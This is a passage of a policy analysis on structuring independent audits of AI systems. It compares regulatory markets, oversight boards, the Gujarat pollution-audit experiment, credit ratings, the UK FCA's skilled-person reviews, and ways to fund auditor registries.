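1. The government decides what result it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as no unjustified discrimination in hiring.
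2. Private regulators develop ways to achieve the result, and apply for a licence by showing that their methods work.
3. Companies must hire one of the licensed regulators, but can choose among them and switch.
4. The government keeps checking the results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that fails to achieve them.

A private regulator would do more than an ordinary auditor. It could write detailed rules for its clients, fine them and monitor their systems continuously. A regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from the vehicles, use AI to detect risky driving and change the software. Hadfield and Clark expect the prospect of profit to attract investment in such tools, and they doubt public agencies would develop them.

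Ball, whose safe-harbour proposal draws on this idea, adds that competition could stop rules from becoming ever more complicated and expensive. Regulators could also specialise. One might write standards for open-weight models, whose developers cannot monitor how people use them because anyone can download and modify them. Ball's version is voluntary, whereas Hadfield and Clark would require companies to hire a regulator.

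A regulatory market could also work across borders without a treaty. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition. Some check the training data, and others run statistical tests or ask panels of people to judge the results. Each country would license only the regulators whose methods it trusted. A software company could then operate in several countries under one regulator, and each country would keep its own definition of fairness.

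#### The objection that regulators would compete on leniency

If companies can choose their regulator, they may choose the least demanding one, as car owners do. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because any regulator that failed to achieve the results the government requires would lose its licence.

This reply is convincing only if the government can measure the results. It can count car accidents, so a lax regulator of self-driving cars would soon stand out. But it can't wait for a series of biological attacks to identify a lax regulator. For that risk, Hadfield and Clark suggest a licensing agency of experts, who would judge whether a regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists. The experts would need much of the technical skill that government supposedly lacks, and they would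 be judging the regulator's methods rather than its results.

The threat of revocation must also be believable. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that this requires enough competing regulators, perhaps with a limit on each one's market share, and that companies must be able to switch easily between them. Frontier AI may have too few developers to support such a market. If five developers shared three regulators, a regulator that lost one client could lose half its income. The government would also hesitate to close a regulator if the other two lacked the capacity to take on its clients. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated developers.

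*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models the problem mathematically. Private regulators first decide whether to invest in good tools and staff. Companies see how careful their regulator is, then decide whether to develop AI safely or cut corners to finish sooner. A careful regulator loses 1 unit of money per client because good work costs more than clients pay, while a careless one breaks even and detects nothing. Without government help, all regulators therefore become careless.

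A flat subsidy doesn't help, because careless regulators collect it too. Suppose the government instead offers 2 units per client under one of these rules:

- **A bounty for each unsafe company caught.** The clients of a careful regulator behave safely because they expect it to catch them. It therefore collects no bounties and still loses 1 unit per client. A careless regulator collects nothing either, but has no costs, so it does better.
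- **Payment unless the regulator missed something.** A careful regulator receives 2 units and makes a profit of 1. The clients of a careless regulator cut corners, the government finds out and withholds the money, and the regulator earns nothing.

Bova and colleagues call the second rule a "vigilant incentive". It rewards regulators for deterring bad behaviour, whereas a bounty rewards them only when deterrence has failed. In their model, when risks are uncertain, a regulatory market with vigilant incentives also balances safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation does.

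The model assumes that careful regulation is unprofitable, so it cannot test whether that is true. It also matches companies with regulators, and letting companies look for a lenient one instead would presumably make matters worse. The most practical difficulty is that the government has to discover what a careless regulator missed. Bova and colleagues accept this, and conclude that a regulatory market needs a government that is itself well equipped to monitor AI companies. A government that relies on competing private regulators would therefore still have to pay for experts of its own.

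### The PIP breast implants

The EU has long relied on competing private assessors, called notified bodies, to approve medical devices. The case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) exposed the weaknesses of this system. PIP could have chosen any of dozens of notified bodies across Europe. It used the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which began certifying PIP's quality system in 1997. PIP then filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel.

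TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the evidence. It didn't have the implants tested or inspect PIP's business records, which might have shown that the company was buying too little medical gel. The French medicines regulator discovered the fraud when it inspected the factory in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

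PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, and there is no good evidence that it chose the firm for being lenient. But competition gave notified bodies little reason to be stricter than the law required. A firm that made surprise visits and tested samples would have cost more and annoyed its clients, who could have moved to a rival. In 2012 reporters for the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested some notified bodies by inventing a hip implant with the same dangerous features as one that its manufacturer had already withdrawn. They found a Slovak body willing to approve it.

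Divided oversight made the problem worse. German authorities supervised TÜV Rheinland, while French authorities were responsible for the factory and for much of the market. The US Food and Drug Administration, a central regulator, inspected the factory in 2000 because PIP wanted to sell saline implants in the United States. It found serious manufacturing violations and published a warning letter, but PIP kept its European certificate for another ten years.

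Victims also found it hard to establish who was to blame. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act if they saw signs of a problem. A Paris appeals court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, more than a decade after the fraud came to light.

The EU kept its competing assessors but tightened the rules for them. Since 2013, experts from the European Commission and other member states have joined national authorities in assessing notified bodies. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 went further:

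- Notified bodies must visit each manufacturer without warning at least once every five years, and test samples.
- A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same device, and must disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that a notified body refused.
- For some high-risk implants, a panel of independent experts reviews the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence.

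These changes make it harder to shop around and make national authorities less likely to protect a weak assessor. They also led to a shortage of assessors. The EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices at the time of the scandal, and many left the market or took years to qualify under the new rules. Manufacturers faced such long queues that in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for older devices, in some cases to the end of 2028. A government that licenses many weak AI auditors and later tightens its standards could face the same shortage.

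### Proposals for an overseer of AI auditors

Several proposals for AI would keep private auditors but put one body in charge of them. Their common model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The PCAOB leaves the audits to private firms, but it sets standards for those firms, inspects their work and can punish them.

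Raji and colleagues recommend an audit oversight board for AI, either within a public agency or as a separate institution that serves the public interest. It would decide what an audit must cover, vet outsiders who want access to AI systems, and discipline auditors who break the rules. It could also decide whether auditors must rotate between clients and whether they may sell those clients other services. They cite research that found PCAOB inspections drove weaker audit firms out of the market as evidence that such a board can help.

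One proposal is to have a professional organisation accredit auditors rather than have the government license them. Licensing tends to reduce the number of people in an occupation, and studies of accountants and dentists found that stricter licensing rules did not produce better work. This is a reason to judge an overseer by how well it checks finished audits rather than by how hard its entrance exam is.

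Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a private nonprofit organisation whose standards would need final government approval. It could accredit auditors, withdraw their accreditation, fine them or refer serious cases for prosecution. A nonprofit could pay more than the government, which would help it recruit people whom AI companies also want to hire. Brundage and colleagues cite American precedents such as FINRA, which regulates securities brokers, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the electricity grid.

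A single overseer could fall under the influence of one government or industry, and Brundage and colleagues suggest safeguards. The body would have several sources of funding, and several governments could appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. International control would make it harder for one president to dismiss the body's leaders or for one company to lobby them. It could also cause deadlock, particularly if the governments disagreed about whether a model was dangerous. Brundage and colleagues would let standards vary between countries, which would avoid some disputes but make audits harder to compare.

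Such a body would probably need new laws. Until then, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, investors, insurers and charities to pay for independent reports on the quality of audits, at least every three months. The reports would cover, among other things, whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Whoever writes them could embarrass a poor auditor but could not remove it from the market.

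#### Should the overseer run tests itself?

Kalkar and colleagues argue that the body overseeing independent verification organisations (IVOs) should not evaluate AI systems itself, because it would then have a conflict of interest when judging other evaluators. Their overseer would admit IVOs and review their work, and could be part of a government or independent. They cite ABET, a nonprofit that accredits university engineering programmes, as proof that an effective accreditor doesn't have to be a public agency. The overseer would approve each IVO only for certain kinds of work, so a firm qualified to assess AI tutors would not automatically be allowed to assess a model's hacking abilities.

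They divide the remaining powers among other institutions. Legislators would decide which systems need an outside evaluation, and a standards body would decide what a proper evaluation involves. An arbitration authority would settle disputes about access to information, and a panel of other IVOs would examine contested findings. Regulators and courts would decide how to act on the results. The FRONTIER Act would separate these roles less strictly, because the Commerce Department would license IVOs and CAISI, part of the same department, would develop evaluation frameworks and standards.

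Kalkar and colleagues' division of labour makes it hard for any one institution to write rules that suit itself. But most of these institutions don't exist yet or have no mandate to oversee IVOs, and a developer could use each of them to delay an unwelcome finding. The arrangement also makes accountability less clear than it would be under a central body. If an approved AI tutor harmed children, the IVO could blame the standard, the standards body could blame the research behind it, and the overseer could say it had reviewed only the documents.

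An overseer that never tests anything may also lose the ability to recognise a bad test. Stein and colleagues advise governments' AI safety institutes to audit advanced systems themselves, partly to build expertise. As a compromise, an overseer can pay a second auditor to repeat a sample of audits with the same access as the first, which Brundage and colleagues mention as one way to inspect auditors. The overseer would then learn whether an audit was sound without competing with the firms it supervises, but it would still need staff who could interpret conflicting results.

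### When public bodies audit directly

Stein and colleagues compared nine existing audit systems to see when governments do the work themselves. Eight are American and cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's audit system for large online platforms. For each, they recorded whether public or private bodies develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it.

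Public bodies were more involved where an industry was critical, meaning that:

- an accident could badly harm outsiders;
- experts were uncertain about the risks;
- it was expensive to check a company's claims;
- the audit required sensitive information.

Public bodies were also more involved where a few companies dominated the market, probably because an agency can handle a small number of audits more easily. In aviation, public bodies take part in all three stages. For radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks only the firms. There are far too many radio devices for one agency to test, and a faulty one rarely kills anyone.

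From this, Stein and colleagues derive a procedure for AI. A government should first ask whether an audit is critical and, if so, use a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints. If the audit is not critical, the government should ask who can do it most efficiently, given the number of audits and the skills they require. It can then choose a suitable auditor for each task. Different audits of the same company may therefore go to different auditors:

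| Type of audit | Suggested auditor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for national security risks that require access to a model's inner workings | Public body, or specialists it appoints | The results could help an attacker, and methods are not standardised |
| Governance and most security audits | Private firms under public oversight | Other industries already have established methods |
| Standard benchmarks that need only ordinary access to the model | Private firms under public oversight | The tests are cheaper and reveal little sensitive information |

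The comparison shows how governments have divided the work, but not whether the results were good. A system with heavy public involvement can still fail, as it did with the 737 MAX. Nine cases are also too few to separate the effects of the factors, and some of the measurements are crude. For example, Stein and colleagues used the length of international standards as one sign of how uncertain a risk is.

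The procedure also depends on how dangerous the user already believes AI to be. On a scale from 1 to 3 that averages all the industry and audit factors, radio devices and company accounts score 1.43, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI scores from 1.7 to 2.86. A government that scores AI at the low end of this range could leave most of the work to private firms, while one that scores it at the high end would have reason to treat AI developers like nuclear plants.

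Direct auditing would require a large staff. Stein and colleagues scaled the workforces of other public bodies to the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024, about $25 billion. An agency would need 600 to 900 people at the staffing level used for aviation, or 100 to 200 at the level used for medical devices. They describe these as rough estimates, and the industry has grown much larger since. Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of auditors needed, since a developer can double its sales without training any more models.

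### Mixed arrangements and when they fit

An audit scheme can combine public and private auditors in several ways. The choice depends mainly on how many systems need an audit and how easily the government can tell a good audit from a bad one.

While there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, it suits frontier AI to have government staff test for a few dangerous capabilities and private auditors cover the rest. Government staff can use classified information about weapons and don't depend on the developer for repeat business. The arrangement fails if the government cannot hire enough experts or if political leaders press the testers to approve a favoured company. Private auditors with access to the same developers would provide some protection, as long as the government could not stop them from publishing their disagreements.

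Thousands of employers use hiring software, and no agency could test every tool in every workplace. Many private firms can do this work if a single overseer sets common methods and repeats a sample of their audits. The overseer needs enough inspectors to make it likely that they catch bad audits, and there must be enough auditors that it can expel one without leaving too few to do the work. Until there are, it could restrict a weak firm to simpler audits instead of expelling it.

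A regulatory market in which the government sets the outcomes is most promising where harm is frequent and easy to measure, such as accidents involving self-driving cars or fraudulent payments that a bank's AI approves. The government can then let private regulators experiment, and compare their results. This model is a poor choice for rare disasters, since a careless regulator may have a perfect record until one happens.

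**Several national overseers that check one another.** Countries that want to trade AI products but won't give up control can accept each other's auditors. The PIP case suggests they should also inspect each other's auditors, share information about failed applications and keep the right to reject a certificate. American states could do the same if Congress doesn't create a federal system. Connecticut could, for instance, ask every applicant whether California had refused or removed it.

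A government may want to change the arrangement as methods improve. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in several industries, including aviation and medical products, learned from continued access to companies' information, wrote more standardised guidelines and gradually left more of the work to private auditors. Similarly, public experts could develop a test for dangerous AI capabilities, and private firms could take over once the test is routine. The government would still need some of its experts, because new models may have capabilities that the test was not designed to find.

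## Who chooses the auditor and who pays

A company that needs an audit usually chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois leaves both the choice and the payment to the developer, and California lets a company pay the independent verification organization (IVO) that assesses it. This arrangement, called auditee-pays, is also common in other industries. Raji and colleagues surveyed ten American third-party audit schemes, covering subjects from children's toys to clinical trials. In the six that use private auditors, the audited company chooses and pays them. In the other four, a regulator sends public employees.

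Raji and colleagues treat choosing and paying as a single feature, but a scheme can separate them:

| | The company pays | Someone else pays |
|---|---|---|
| **The company chooses** | Audits of company accounts; Illinois's audits of AI developers | A government voucher that a company could spend at any auditor |
| **Someone else chooses** | Some reviews of UK financial firms; pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat since 2015 | Inspections of US nursing homes |

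A company gains more influence over an auditor by choosing it than by paying it. If a developer owes a fixed fee to an auditor it can't replace, the auditor has little reason to please it. If the government pays but the developer chooses, auditors still compete to please the developer. Evaluators of frontier AI can feel this pressure even when a charity pays them. They need the developer to give them access to its next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this may lead them to avoid findings that could make the developer refuse.

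### How future fees can bend a finding

Suppose an auditor charges a developer $1 million a year and hopes to keep the contract for another four years. The auditor discovers that the developer skipped an important safety test. If it reports this, there is a 50% chance that the developer will hire someone else. Reporting would therefore cost the auditor an expected $2 million, half of the $4 million in future fees.

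A penalty for false reports can outweigh this $2 million loss, but only if the auditor thinks it might get caught. If the penalty is $5 million, the chance of detection has to be more than 40%, because 40% of $5 million is $2 million. If the oversight body catches only one false report in five, the penalty has to be more than $10 million.

California bans payments to IVOs that depend on the result, but this wouldn't help here. The auditor receives the same $1 million this year whatever it reports, and the pressure comes from the fees it hopes to earn later. A scheme can reduce that pressure by making it harder for the developer to leave:

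| Rule on changing auditors | Chance of losing the contract | Expected loss from an honest report | Detection rate needed with a $5 million penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can leave at will | 50% | $2 million | 40% |
| The developer needs a regulator's permission to leave | 10% | $400,000 | 8% |
| Someone else assigns the auditor every year | 0% | Nothing | None |

Assigning auditors to developers removes the auditor's fear of losing a client, but it doesn't make the auditor diligent. An auditor that could save $500,000 by skipping its tests would still need to face a 10% chance of detection to be deterred. The developer could also offer it a bribe.

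These numbers are invented, and real incentives are more complicated. An auditor with plenty of other work would lose only the profit on the contract, since its staff could move to another client. But a reputation for leniency could attract new clients, which would make a false report more tempting.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator on a field experiment to test what happens when companies lose control of their auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

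Gujarat's High Court introduced pollution audits in 1996, after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. Factories hired and paid the auditors. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for a false report. But a factory could still buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the required samples. Regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable.

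The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half of them, picked at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Factories under the old system reported paying about $480 on average.
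3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

The remaining factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also tested a sample of these factories, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

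Under the old system, auditors invented many of their results. For soot and other airborne particles, they reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, while the backchecks found that 59% did. They reported readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, for 73% of factories, compared with 19% in the backchecks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

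The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories in the new one, so better auditors joining the experiment can't fully explain the improvement. Some false reporting remained, however. Auditors in the new system placed 39% of factories just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

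Factories in the new system polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, reports this as a 28% reduction. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extreme readings in the comparison group made the average reduction larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped these readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

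The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions in pollution, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where they were likely to lead to a severe penalty.

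#### Which change made the difference

The sample was too small to test each change separately, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. There is weaker evidence that the risk of a backcheck did too.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If no one checks the work, an auditor can keep a higher fee or share it with the factory. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable despite the backchecks. And an assigned auditor who is paid too little to take samples will probably keep making up the results.

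The experiment also didn't test a fund that companies pay into, because the pool contained money raised for the study. Factories were no more likely to submit an audit under the new system. About three in ten filed no report in a typical year under either system, some because they had closed or were exempt.

Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and factories pay a fixed price. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that helped fund the experiment, found that the regulator still hadn't introduced on-site backchecks, and that officials reviewed the audit reports instead. The 80% reduction is therefore weak evidence of how well the system works without backchecks. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, two other Indian states, considered similar reforms but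 didn't adopt them.

### From factories to AI developers

All of Gujarat's auditors were certified, yet some of the same firms reported differently once someone other than the company being audited chose, paid and checked them. This suggests that an entrance test may not be enough to keep AI auditors honest. However, several features of the experiment would be hard to reproduce in AI.

Pollution limits are numerical, so two laboratories can check compliance by measuring the same chimney within days of each other. An overseer could similarly repeat an AI benchmark if the developer kept a copy of the model. A judgement that a developer's safety plan was adequate would be much harder to check, because two honest auditors could disagree. A bonus for matching the second auditor could then lead the first to write whatever it expected the second to conclude.

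Gujarat's auditors made up readings, which a backcheck can expose. A dishonest AI auditor might instead agree to leave a risky product out of the audit or describe a serious weakness as an area for improvement. Someone who repeated the auditor's tests would get the same results and might miss the problem.

Reassigning auditors at random every year would also waste some of what they learn. Gujarat's auditors spent about three days a year at each factory and used a standard form. An auditor may need far longer to understand how a frontier developer trains its models and makes safety decisions. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year at a time.

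Gujarat's regulator could shut a factory down, but making audit reports more honest might change little under a law like New York City's, which sets no passing score for hiring tools.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit ratings are the best-known failure of a system in which the party being assessed pays the assessor. Banks could shop around for top ratings on their mortgage securities, but how much this caused the ratings to fail is less clear.

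Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that payment biased credit ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency, a business-oriented team that rated complex debt securities and a surveillance team that monitored them. The surveillance team was more accurate, and the gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

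Neither study measures how much of the 2008 ratings failure was due to how agencies were paid. Strobl and Xia studied ratings of companies, which are easier to judge than bundles of mortgages. Rating agencies underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the United States at once, and an agency paid by investors could have made that mistake too. A different payer would probably have made the ratings less generous, but they could still have been badly wrong.

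In 2008, New York Attorney General Andrew Cuomo reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required banks to pay for ratings upfront. Banks could no longer refuse to pay for a rating they disliked, but they could still give their next contract to a more generous agency.

### Letting insurers, customers or the state pay

AI companies and charities pay for most outside assessments of frontier AI today. Brundage and colleagues list several other possible payers but don't recommend any yet, because there is little evidence on how well each arrangement works.

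Insurers have a clear reason to want accurate audits, but they care mainly about losses they would have to cover. An insurer has little reason to investigate a hiring tool if rejected applicants rarely find out why they were rejected and never sue. It also has limited interest in a catastrophe that would cost far more than its policy's maximum payout. An insurer that wants a large developer as a client might even prefer a lenient auditor.

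Customers such as hospitals and banks want to know whether the AI they buy is reliable, but if one hospital pays for an audit and publishes it, every other hospital can use the result for free, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Kalkar and colleagues add that these customers rarely have access to the developer's information that a thorough evaluation requires. The developer would still have to give the auditor access, and could refuse an auditor it disliked.

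The state can pay for audits out of taxes, but politicians can cut the budget if the findings are inconvenient. Kalkar and colleagues also think the public shouldn't pay to check risks that companies create and profit from. They prefer the American system for new medicines, in which drug companies have paid fees since 1992 towards the government's review of their products, but the regulator decides whether a drug is safe.

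Governments and companies can also share the cost. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and from vehicle makers. Separate committees that are independent of both funders oversee and review its research. This protects the researchers from pressure by either funder, but the institute could still suffer if one funder withdrew.

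### When the regulator orders the review and the company pays

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order an outside expert, known as a skilled person, to examine a financial firm it has concerns about. The FCA decides what the review covers, and the firm pays.

The FCA seldom takes the choice of reviewer away from the company. The FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26* shows that it ordered 31 reviews that year and appointed the reviewer in 5 of them, while the firms under review appointed the other 26. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* records another eight between April and June 2026, and the FCA contracted directly with none of those reviewers.

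The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has the same power and also uses it sparingly. It ordered nine reviews in the three months to November 2025 and made none of the appointments directly, according to Bank of England (2026). In the three months to May 2026, it made one of four appointments directly, according to the Bank of England's *Skilled Persons Reviews commissioned in Q1 2026/27*.

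When a firm appoints the reviewer, the FCA must approve its choice. A reviewer that wants more work must therefore satisfy both firms and the FCA. In 2025/26, 11 reviewers handled all 31 cases, so the FCA probably sees the same reviewers often enough to remember which ones did poor work.

The FCA's control over the scope may matter as much as its veto. A bank can't steer the reviewer away from the department that caused the concern. An AI regulator could also set the scope of audits, even if it let developers nominate their auditors. For example, it could require an audit to cover models the developer uses only internally.

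The 19 skilled-person reviews that finished in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, or £2.5 million each on average. Firms have complained about the cost for years. Around 2014, Out-Law's *Increasing cost of financial services skilled person reports reflects "frightening trend"* reported that regulators were ordering fewer reviews while the cost to firms rose sharply.

It isn't clear whether reviews cost more when the regulator appoints the reviewer. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) lists one review that the FCA contracted itself, which cost £257,940, and two that firms contracted, which cost a combined £366,844. Three reviews of different companies are too few for a useful comparison.

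The FCA orders these reviews when it has a particular concern or wants further analysis, so they are a better model for an extra investigation than for a yearly audit. Kalkar and colleagues would use a similar panel of IVOs for additional assessments, for example when someone disputes an earlier finding.

### A pooled fund with a separate administrator

Kalkar and colleagues propose taking the choice of auditor and control of the payment away from the company. The law would require AI companies to pay into a fund in advance. An oversight body would decide which IVOs were qualified, and a fund administrator within that body would choose among them and pay them. The administrator would have its own governance, in which neither companies nor IVOs would take part.

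A typical evaluation would go like this:

1. Qualified IVOs bid for the work by submitting a plan for the evaluation.
2. A committee compares their methods, expertise, staff and security. Its members serve fixed terms and step aside if they have a conflict of interest. They compare prices only among bids that are good enough.
3. If several IVOs qualify, the administrator rotates the work or holds a competition that doesn't depend on price alone.
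4. The company can object if it can document a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it can't pick the replacement.
5. The administrator pays the IVO in stages, when it has collected the data, delivered the evidence and submitted its assessment.

The administrator wouldn't need to see the findings, so it would have less opportunity to reward favourable ones. IVOs wouldn't earn more for discovering more failures, since that could tempt them to exaggerate. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, they would receive no bonus for accuracy, but the quality of their past work would affect their chances of future assignments.

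The administrator would divide the money into five accounts:

| Account | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| Core verification | The regular evaluations |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests and responses to incidents |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Training, tests of evaluators' skills and methods that any IVO can use |
| Public reporting | Summaries of findings across many evaluations |
| Administration and oversight | The registry, appeals, security and checks on the fund itself |

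The protected reserve comes closest to Gujarat's backchecks. Neither the companies nor the original IVO could veto a repeat test. But the administrator would release this money only when documented evidence or risks justified it, whereas every reading in Gujarat's new system had a 20% chance of a backcheck. If an IVO wrote a plausible false report, the administrator might have no reason to fund a repeat test. The oversight body would also review some evaluations at random, which would help if its reviewers repeated tests instead of only reading files.

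#### Weaknesses of the fund

Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing funds, but none is a close precedent. American listed companies pay fees that support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, yet they still choose and pay their own auditors. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's moderation of posts, but the board depends on Meta for further money. Clothing brands jointly fund the International Accord on factory safety, but they join voluntarily.

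The fund could also make auditors dependent on its administrator. An auditor that offends a client today can look for another, but if a single administrator assigned all the work, an IVO that offended it could go out of business. The administrator might favour firms it already knew, or a government might press it to send a lenient evaluator to an important national company. Published rules and yearly audits of the fund's accounts would make either problem easier to notice. A random draw among the qualified bidders would leave less room for favouritism than a committee's decision.

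### Objections to assigned auditors

Choosing auditors by lottery could assign an audit to a firm without the right expertise. Specialists in hiring discrimination might have to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. A scheme can avoid this by drawing only from firms qualified for the task, as Kalkar and colleagues propose. But the company being audited may know better than the administrator which firms understand its technology. It should be able to explain what expertise the audit needs before the administrator asks for bids, as long as it doesn't write the requirements so narrowly that only its preferred firm qualifies.

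There are too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had about 15 to 20. If only three organisations can do a certain test and two have ties to the developer, the third is the only independent option and can charge what it likes.

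Gujarat had an easier start because 42 audit firms were working in the sample in the experiment's first year, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it could take. An AI scheme could begin by assigning auditors for routine work, such as bias tests of hiring tools, and use the fund to train people for rarer tasks.

The small number of developers also makes evaluators more dependent on them outside audits. An evaluator assigned to audit a developer this year might want access to that developer's models for its own research next year. A legal right to the access an audit requires would help, but it wouldn't cover that research.

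Cost control is weak because an administrator spends other people's money and a company that can't change its auditor can't bargain over the price. Skilled-person reviews are expensive, which suggests that companies' complaints about this deserve attention, even though the firms under review choose most of the reviewers. Kalkar and colleagues propose that bidders who meet the technical requirements compete on price, and that a public body approve the fund's budget.

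A higher fee can also mean that the auditor is doing the required work. The fee in the Gujarat experiment was nearly twice what factories normally paid, but the normal fee didn't cover the required samples. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the whole reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300 through lower pollution.

A flat fee would be harder to set in AI, where one audit may need a week of standard tests and another a long investigation. If the fee is too low, auditors will cut corners, and if it is too high, companies will pay for unnecessary work. Prices based on an approved plan, as in the pooled fund, are more flexible, but they give auditors a reason to propose more tests than the job requires. The administrator would therefore need staff who can judge which tests are necessary.

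### Where companies already choose

Illinois and California let developers choose their own auditors, and paying auditors from a pooled fund would probably require new legislation in either state. Smaller changes could still reduce the risk that an auditor loses a client for reporting honestly. A multi-year contract that the developer could end early only for a good reason would protect the auditor from immediate dismissal. However, the developer could still pick a lenient auditor at the start, and an auditor might soften its reports as the contract neared renewal.

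A regulator could also require developers to explain why they change auditors, and ask the outgoing auditor for its own account. California's Government Operations Agency could probably add a similar requirement when it writes its rules on IVOs' independence. If IVOs had to tell the agency whenever a client dropped them after an unfavourable finding, the agency could see which companies were shopping for a better result and look more closely at the auditors they hired next.

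## Fees and levies that fund the registry and the oversight body

Keeping the list of auditors, answering complaints and investigating misconduct all require funding, no matter who pays for the audits. A pooled fund that pays auditors could set money aside for this work, but California's registry and most other schemes have no such fund. The money can come from auditors, the companies they audit or taxpayers.

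| Source of money | Who bears the cost | Who may be kept out | Whom the oversight body depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat registration fee | All auditors equally | Small and new auditors | A large number of registrants |
| Fee scaled to an auditor's revenue | Mostly large auditors | Few, if small firms pay little | The largest auditors |
| Levy on audited companies | AI companies and, indirectly, their customers | Small developers, unless they are exempt | The largest developers, and whoever approves the levy |
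| Charge for each certificate | Companies that get certified | Companies with little money | A steady flow of certificates |
| General taxation | Taxpayers | No one | The legislature |

A flat fee is easy to administer but takes a larger share of a small firm's income. A $20,000 fee is 5% of income for a two-person firm that earns $400,000 a year, and 0.02% for a firm that earns $100 million. The small firm can't easily raise its prices to cover the fee, because it competes with large firms that spread the same cost over many more audits.

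With a fee of 2% of revenue, the same two firms would pay $8,000 and $2 million. But a large accountancy practice may earn very little of its revenue from AI audits, so the fee should probably apply only to its AI audit revenue. The practice would then have a reason to describe some of its audits as consultancy. The oversight body could also become reluctant to expel the firms that pay the most. If one firm supplied 30% of the budget, expelling it would mean cutting staff or charging everyone else more.

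If general taxation funds the registry and the oversight body, no auditor is kept out by fees, and no auditor or developer can threaten the budget by leaving. However, the legislature can cut that budget. California will probably have to use tax money to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), because legislators amended SB 813 to remove the power to charge applicants a fee.

### What California's registry could cost an auditor

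California's other new law, AB 1405, charges the auditors instead. The enacted text on CalMatters requires the Government Operations Agency to set yearly registration fees that don't exceed the reasonable costs of administering the act, and to review them periodically. The money goes into a separate fund, which the agency can spend only when the legislature appropriates it.

The agency estimated in 2025 that the programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis, also on CalMatters, this covered:

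- building a public system for enrolling auditors and reporting misconduct;
- staff to run the programme, develop the software and manage the data;
- maintenance, complaints, compliance and coordination with enforcement agencies;
- management of the fund.

If fees had to cover the whole cost and every auditor paid the same amount, the fee would depend on how many registered:

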